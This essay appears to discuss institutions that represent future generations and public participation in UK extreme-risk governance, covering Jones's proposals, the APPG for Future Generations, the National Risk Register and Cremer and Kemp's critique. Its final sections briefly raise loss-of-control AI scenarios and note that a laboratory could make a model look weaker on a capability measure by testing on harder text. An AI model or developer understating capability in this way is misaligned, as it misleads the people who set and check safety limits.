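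Finland's committee consists of 17 members of parliament, drawn from all the parties in proportion to their seats. They study long-term questions, including the effects of new technology, and respond to a report on the country's future that the government produces every four years. The committee has almost no formal power, and cannot block a bill or act on a citizen's complaint. But the government has tended to adopt its responses, and the committee has lasted longer than any other institution in the comparison.

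The authors infer that giving an institution too much power too early provokes politicians to remove it. Israel's experience supports this. Members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Partly for this reason and partly because of cost, nobody replaced the first commissioner when the five-year term ended. The institutions in Hungary and Finland both began with backing from across the political spectrum, so initial public support does not explain the difference between them.

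Six cases are too few to settle whether weaker institutions last longer, and a British example in the same paper points the other way. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission could only analyse and advise, yet the government abolished it in 2010. It is also unclear whether Finland's committee did more good than Hungary's commissioner. The commissioner's four years of winning cases might have prevented more lasting damage than the committee's decades of reports, but the paper does not measure either.

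Singapore raises a problem for anyone who links concern for the future with public participation. Its centre has developed methods for noticing faint signs of unlikely but very damaging events, which is close to what a government needs for extreme risks, but it has done little to involve the general public. The authors suggest that Singapore can plan far ahead partly because the same party has governed for half a century. They doubt the model would transfer easily to Britain, where governments expect to lose power.

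### What became of the recommendations

For Britain, the authors propose starting with an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group with little power made up of members of both Houses who share an interest. They also want research institutes, including CSER, to form an expert panel to advise the government. Ministers would have to describe each bill's long-term risks in its explanatory notes, and any future British Bill of Rights should protect later generations. Eventually, a joint committee of both Houses would check every bill. The authors also say that any such institution should have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, since most of the six concentrated on other things.

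Jones and her co-authors reject Rupert Read's proposal for a third chamber of randomly selected citizens who could veto laws that threatened future people's basic needs. They do not expect an institution with a veto to last and have doubts about choosing its members by lot. They concede that their own proposals may fall far short of what future generations need.

Cambridge students created the parliamentary group in October 2017, after the research project, and launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018 (CSER, 2018). Sam, a former member of its secretariat, reports in the review *APPG for Future Generations* that it had 23 parliamentary members in March 2019 and 100 by January 2021. The group cost £63,500 to run over the 13 months to June 2021, according to its own report, so its membership was large for its budget.

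The group's advice paper, *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019), drew on the comparison of six institutions. It recommended a mainly advisory body with no veto, on the Welsh model. It also proposed that the national risk assessment, which covered the next two years, should cover at least the next 25 and include existential threats. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, used this research to draft a private member's bill, which he introduced in October 2019. It did not become law in that session.

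Jones and colleagues describe the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding, but critics called the Act "toothless", and the commissioner's office complained that it lacked power and resources. The office believed it could challenge public bodies in court, but by 2019 it had not tried.

Sam says the parliamentary group contributed to a House of Lords committee on risk management in 2020 and to a government promise in 2021 to review how it assesses risks. In December 2025, Sam judged the resulting changes "incremental, although not transformative". The Scottish government's plan for its own commissioner, which the group had also claimed as a result, now looks somewhat unlikely to go ahead. Sam is an insider, though these assessments are less flattering than insiders' usually are.

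The authors had chosen this kind of group partly to avoid political hostility, but it lapsed in March 2024 for lack of staff. Its secretariat had shrunk to one person, who had to leave to care for family, and there was no steady funding to hire a replacement. The group registered again and resumed its events in November 2025.

The expert panel does not seem to have been set up. CSER has hosted the group's secretariat and continues to support its work, but this is less than a joint panel of institutes with a mandate to influence policy.

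### Can anyone take part on behalf of the unborn?

Future people cannot even answer a consultation, the weakest form of participation. A proxy can argue for what they will probably need, but future people cannot choose the proxy, give instructions or complain about the result.

Indigenous representatives can also have uncertain authority. Jones reports that international bodies have not required Indigenous organisations to prove that they are representative. But an Indigenous people can disown a delegate who misrepresents it and send someone else. Much of *Self-Determination as Voice* argues against letting others speak for a people, because a government's interests may differ from the people's and they may have no way to hold it to account. Both objections apply more strongly to a proxy for the unborn.

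The parliamentary group's history shows how much depends on who speaks for future people. Under Sam, who did most of the secretariat's work from March 2019 until early 2021, the group worked on risk management, pandemic preparedness and long-term decision-making in government. After a colleague with a background in defence took over, it moved to defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Sam says the change of staff had "a big effect" on the topics, though future people's interests had presumably stayed the same.

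A proxy also has to choose between interests that later generations might share. The Welsh Act helped to stop an expansion of the M4 motorway, which the advice paper cites as a possible conflict between future generations' needs for infrastructure and for a healthy environment. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, asks how many representatives future people should have. If the number depended on how many people a decision affected, the unborn could outvote the living on almost everything, but with a single seat they would lose whenever their interests conflicted with everyone else's.

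The reasons Jones gives for participation apply only in part to future generations. A proxy can offer only forecasts, not first-hand testimony, and a government could get forecasts from its own specialists. Unborn people do not have to cooperate with today's policies, so winning their trust would not help those policies succeed. The argument about burdens is much stronger, because decision-makers can easily leave burdens to people who are absent, and unborn people always are. That is a good reason to appoint an advocate, but the advocate would be there to secure a fairer distribution of burdens, and future people would still have no part in the decision. Jones and colleagues accordingly write of "representation".

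In Hungary, living citizens brought complaints and the commissioner pursued them, which combined participation with representation. This works when present and future people suffer from the same pollution. It would work less well against an engineered pandemic that has not happened, since nobody yet has an injury to complain about.

The proxy's position is even stranger when the risk is extinction. The authors acknowledge the philosophical problem that present actions affect which people will exist and how many. If humanity died out next year, no later generations would exist to suffer the loss, so a proxy arguing against the danger would represent people who will exist only if the argument succeeds. Someone who finds that incoherent can still oppose extinction for the sake of living people, who would die in it and can speak for themselves.

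## Experts and the public in decisions about extreme risks

Living people can speak for themselves about extreme risks, but specialists and officials do most of the assessment and largely decide how to respond. The United Kingdom is a useful case for examining this expert-led governance because a parliamentary committee has studied its system closely and the government has had to answer the criticism publicly.

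### Britain's national risk assessment

The central document is the National Security Risk Assessment, which the Cabinet Office coordinates. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how officials produced it. Each government department looked for risks in its own field. After consulting scientists, intelligence agencies and industry, it wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which falls between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Expert groups reviewed the scenarios, departments scored them, and senior advisers and ministers approved the assessment. Each risk then had one department in charge of planning for it.

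The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks. Officials scored each from one to five for its impact and for its likelihood over the next two years. Each extra point meant a tenfold increase, so a risk with an impact of five and a likelihood of one carried about the same expected harm as a risk with those scores reversed. But the impact scale stops at five, so human extinction could score no higher than a national power cut, which scores five in the 2026 edition. The Lords committee's definition of "extreme risk" is similarly broad and includes events that devastate only one country or region.

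The assessment is classified, and the public gets a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The committee read the less secret of the assessment's two versions and concluded that much of it could safely be published. It suspected that officials sometimes kept things secret because they feared criticism. It also found that the assessment received little independent challenge. Nine expert groups checked parts of the work, but it was hard to find out who their members were, and some of the public bodies that reviewed natural hazards lacked the security clearance to read everything relevant. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the process, told the committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority".

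The system failed badly over Covid-19. The 2017 register projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, and the main pandemic scenario assumed influenza. Outside epidemiologists might have questioned both assumptions, but a random group of citizens probably would not have. Much of the committee's evidence therefore supports bringing in more experts, which is a different reform from bringing in the public. The committee wanted voluntary groups to contribute what they knew about local risks, and it wanted a new parliamentary committee to "democratise" risk planning. But it mostly described the public as people who should prepare for emergencies and help when one came.

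In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed in principle to share as much of the assessment as possible and accepted a yearly debate in Parliament. They postponed a decision on the independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience that the committee wanted. They declined to make operators of critical infrastructure publish their plans for keeping services running, warning that publication could create security risks. Several hundred people had contributed to a review of the assessment method, but they came from departments, agencies, universities, Parliament and local emergency bodies.

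The government has since become more open. The UK Government said that it had left information out of its 2023 register only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) describes the latest edition, which lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, as "transparent by default", though it still omits some highly sensitive subjects. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies now review the assessments. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that each panel has an independent chair. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office ran a pilot in which outside specialists scrutinised the government's preparations for a nationwide crisis.

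These changes address much of the complaint about outside challenge, but they do less for ordinary citizens. The full assessment is still classified, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is aimed at professional emergency planners.

### What CSER told the committee

In January 2021, five researchers from Jones's former centre, including Avin and Sundaram, sent the committee evidence. Jones was not one of them, but *Written evidence (RSK0063)* cites the policy proposals in the 2018 paper on future generations. The researchers ask the government to make sure its process can handle global catastrophic and existential risks, which are harder to assess than floods or terrorist attacks because they are complex and unprecedented.

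They also describe global injustice as a driver of extreme risk. They urge the committee to consider how inequality might "fatally undercut" efforts to reduce such risks, and how policies could be legitimate and win "meaningful and authentic support from across society". This is close to Jones's argument that participation makes policies more credible, but they leave open how to do it.

The CSER researchers' own methods for finding risks rely on specialists. In one, experts investigate a question, discuss it, make estimates and then combine them. The researchers look for a diverse group of experts and appoint a "red team" to challenge the results. In their evidence to the inquiry, the public matters mainly when a policy needs support and has little part in deciding which dangers deserve one. Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, sat on the inquiry's committee.

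### Why leave it to the experts?

Many questions about extreme risks are technical. Predicting what a severe solar storm would do to the electricity grid requires knowledge of magnetic fields and transformers, which most people lack. Jones would reply that residents know things a distant assessor does not. This is convincing about vulnerability, but not about the storm's effects on the grid. Residents know, for example, which elderly people on their street depend on electrical medical equipment, and the UK Government itself accepts that local groups know their communities' weaknesses.

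The case for secrecy is strong when someone might misuse the information. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) gives the example of a method for making a highly infectious pathogen, which would be dangerous as soon as anyone published it. David Blagden, a lecturer in international security, gave the Lords committee the best answer on when secrecy is justified. He accepted it for malicious risks but objected to extending it to non-malicious ones, since outsiders cannot challenge assumptions they never see. Publishing a flood plan, for example, does not make a flood more dangerous. His distinction would still keep information about engineered pandemics and attacks using AI largely secret, much as the Aarhus Convention's exceptions do for defence. A parliamentary committee with access to the secret papers could examine those risks, but elected representatives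 would then be taking part on the public's behalf.

Emergencies also leave little time. Britain would probably have about 12 hours' warning of a severe solar storm, and would learn how badly it was going to hit only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. That is too little time to hold a public hearing, but the public could help decide beforehand which services should get power first, and officials could follow that plan on the day. This approach works well only for dangers that planners have foreseen.

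Jones might add that people cooperate more readily with rules they helped to make. The Lords committee observed that people responded well to the pandemic when properly informed, and that early pessimism about their behaviour was misplaced. But these observations were about informing people, and do not show that consulting them would have improved compliance.

Opening a decision to the public can give organised interests another way to influence it. The climate talks, for example, attract many fossil fuel lobbyists. But closing the process does not remove those interests, because British departments already consult industry when they write their scenarios. An open process at least lets rivals and journalists see who argued for what. Choosing participants by lot would give lobbyists less control over who attends, but Jones is poorly placed to recommend this, having expressed doubts about it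 in the 2018 paper.

The hardest objection to answer is that the public may not care enough about unlikely disasters. Nathan and Hyams cite research suggesting that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with lesser catastrophes, or expect an existential catastrophe within the next 500 years. A more democratic process might therefore spend less on preventing one.

Governments neglect these risks too. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the House of Lords that governments have little incentive to prepare for any given disaster because it is unlikely to happen during their term. The 16 policymakers and other specialists whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed were widely sceptical of existing arrangements, and several thought these would improve only after a disaster. But if politicians neglect these risks because voters do not reward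 preparation, more public influence could worsen the neglect. That is an argument for an expert body with some independence from elections, and Jones's reasons do not refute it. People might take unlikely disasters more seriously after studying the evidence together, but advocates of participation would have to show that they do.

### Acceptable risks and fair burdens

The case for experts is strongest on questions of fact. Suppose a laboratory that develops vaccines has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that would kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year. If the vaccines save 200 lives a year, the laboratory is expected to save more people than it kills. Biologists and statisticians are the right people to estimate these figures.

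But suppose only rich countries get the vaccines, while the virus would spread everywhere. The calculation does not show whether people who will never receive the vaccine should have to accept the danger, or whether a society should prefer a steady loss of 200 lives to a small chance of losing a million. Someone who understands viruses has no special authority on either question. Jones's concern about burdens is much more persuasive here, because the people who would run the risk without the benefit are also the least likely to take part in the decision.

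The two kinds of question are hard to keep apart in practice. In the British assessment, officials score a risk's impact on human welfare, the economy, the environment and other areas on the same five-point scale, so they must decide how large an economic loss deserves the same score as a given number of deaths. Choosing the reasonable worst case involves a similar judgment, because a government that plans for a milder scenario accepts the risk of a worse one. Nathan and Hyams point to studies of science policymakers who presented choices about values as technical ones, and so obscured the reasons for them or avoided responsibility.

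A government could reduce this problem by publishing the scales and letting outsiders debate them, which would reveal nothing useful to a terrorist.

### Cremer and Kemp's argument

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) extend the argument from government to research. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider by far the most influential in the study of existential risk. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that there is value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, regardless of who enjoys it or when they live. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future.

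They argue that these beliefs affect what counts as a danger. The usual definition of existential risk refers to the loss of humanity's "potential", so anyone who applies it needs a view of what that potential is. Bostrom's original account would count a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, though many people would find that future attractive.

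Few people seem to share the beliefs behind this account. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The researchers are concentrated at a few elite universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of their funding. Yet their ideas have reached the UN Secretary-General and the British government. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous for so small a group to have so much influence over which risks humanity takes, especially when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

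Cremer and Kemp take the philosopher Toby Ord as an example. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century and recommends research on making advanced AI safe. They ask why he does not recommend delaying or stopping its development, or putting it under democratic control. They suspect that the techno-utopian vision of the future, in which AI is central, has influenced his advice.

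They propose making the field more diverse and letting the public judge its policy recommendations democratically. They would also separate the scientific study of catastrophes and extinction from the ethics of which futures are worth having, though they admit that values will always affect risk analysis to some extent. Kemp, Xu and colleagues make a similar proposal about climate change in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, where they want assessments of catastrophic warming to be "fed into open deliberative democratic methods". Specialists would still do the science, but would no longer make the final decision on how to respond.

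Critics reply that democratic control of funding would make it almost impossible to support long shots or neglected causes. The point has some force, because a cause is usually neglected when most people do not think it is important. Research on existential risk might have failed a popular vote 20 years ago. But the objection is about who pays for research, and a private foundation could still fund an unpopular idea while a democratic body decided whether the government should act on it. Cremer and Kemp worry more about policy than research, though their demand for a more diverse field would probably affect funding too.

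Cremer and Kemp also concede that a view can be unpopular and true. They argue that relying on one unusual view is risky while the moral questions are unsettled. That is a reason to consult more widely, but it does not oblige anyone to follow the majority. If the public cared little about extinction, Cremer and Kemp would have to choose between democracy and their own belief that the subject is vital.

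Like Cremer and Kemp, Jones criticises Ord, and their conclusions are similar. But Jones asks who caused a danger and who will suffer from it, while Cremer and Kemp ask whose values went into the definition. Cremer and Kemp come closer to Jones in their later version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), where they complain that the field serves elites who also contribute to existential risk.

The remedies differ more. Cremer and Kemp favor surveys and public deliberation, in which each person counts as one member of humanity. Jones, an international lawyer, favors rights and formal places in institutions. A random sample of the world's population would include few Indigenous people, and none would be there to represent their people. In Jones's view, an Indigenous people has a claim to take part as a people, however small it is. Jones also trusts specialists more than Cremer and Kemp do. The 2018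 paper proposed that a panel of research institutes, including CSER, advise the British government. Cremer and Kemp want to dilute that kind of influence.

### Consulting the public in 2025 and 2026

Britain's recent efforts to involve the public fall well short of either remedy. In July 2025 the government opened a public consultation on whether the emergency services, councils and other main responders should have a stronger legal duty to work with voluntary, community and faith groups. The consultation concerned how organisations cooperate in an emergency and did not cover which risks the country should accept. It has not produced a new duty so far. In its reply that December, the government promised more analysis and said it would consider alternatives to legislation, according to the Cabinet Office.

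The government has also begun an annual survey of how people perceive risks and prepare for them, and it plans a "National Conversation" about security. At these outreach events, officials will explain current threats, the role of wider society and the reasons for spending more on defence. Because the events start from the conclusion that defence spending should rise, they are closer to a campaign than to a deliberation.

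Organisers of a deliberative panel would choose its members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the panel resembled the population in age, income and region. Members would question specialists who disagreed with one another, discuss the evidence over several days and write recommendations. The government would promise in advance to say which it accepted and why. Without that promise, ministers could ignore the panel and still claim credit for holding it. Jones worries about this "illusion of inclusion" in the case of Indigenous peoples.

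### Who would set the limits on AI?

The public has little say over AI in the national assessment either. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He said that the government treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and that the science department kept a separate register of AI risks. The guide to the July 2026 register still lists AI as a chronic risk. That category suits gradual job losses better than a sudden loss of control, which would be an emergency.

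Companies may in any case make some of the most important decisions. For example, the leading AI laboratories could agree among themselves on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Applying Jones's questions about inclusion to such an agreement is an inference from Jones's work, and the answers below are not Jones's own.

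The laboratories would take part, since the agreement would be between them. They can act without waiting for a treaty, and they have the technical knowledge needed to choose a measure of ability. One candidate is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on average, using a geometric mean, has a perplexity of ten. But few members of the public would think to object that perplexity does not show how well a model carries out a long task, or that a laboratory could make its model look weaker by testing it on harder text.

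Once the laboratories had a reliable measure, someone would still have to choose a limit by deciding how much more capable than people a system may become, what chance of disaster is tolerable and how much proof of safety is enough. Everyone would be exposed if the safeguards failed, while the companies and their investors would receive an unusually large share of the profits. If the companies made these decisions, they would be setting the acceptable level of a risk that they create and other people mostly bear. Jones's argument about burdens is strongest in this situation.

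Wider participation would not necessarily produce stricter limits. Patients waiting for new medicines might want faster progress, and so might poorer countries that hope AI will bring them better schools and hospitals. People who expect to lose their jobs might want slower progress. If the laboratories decided alone, they would have to guess at all these interests, and they have a commercial reason to favour their own.

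Governments could leave measuring risk to specialists and let the public help set the limits. A panel chosen by lot could consider what level of risk is tolerable, and an elected legislature could then decide. Laboratories would publish their evidence on safeguards, except for details that would help an attacker. To avoid delaying every new model, the panel would set general conditions in advance, and specialists would check whether each model met them.

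A panel in one country would still leave out most of the people at risk. An international panel would be fairer, but no international body has the authority to make the laboratories obey it. The laboratories could ignore the panel's advice or move their work to a country that had not agreed to the limits.
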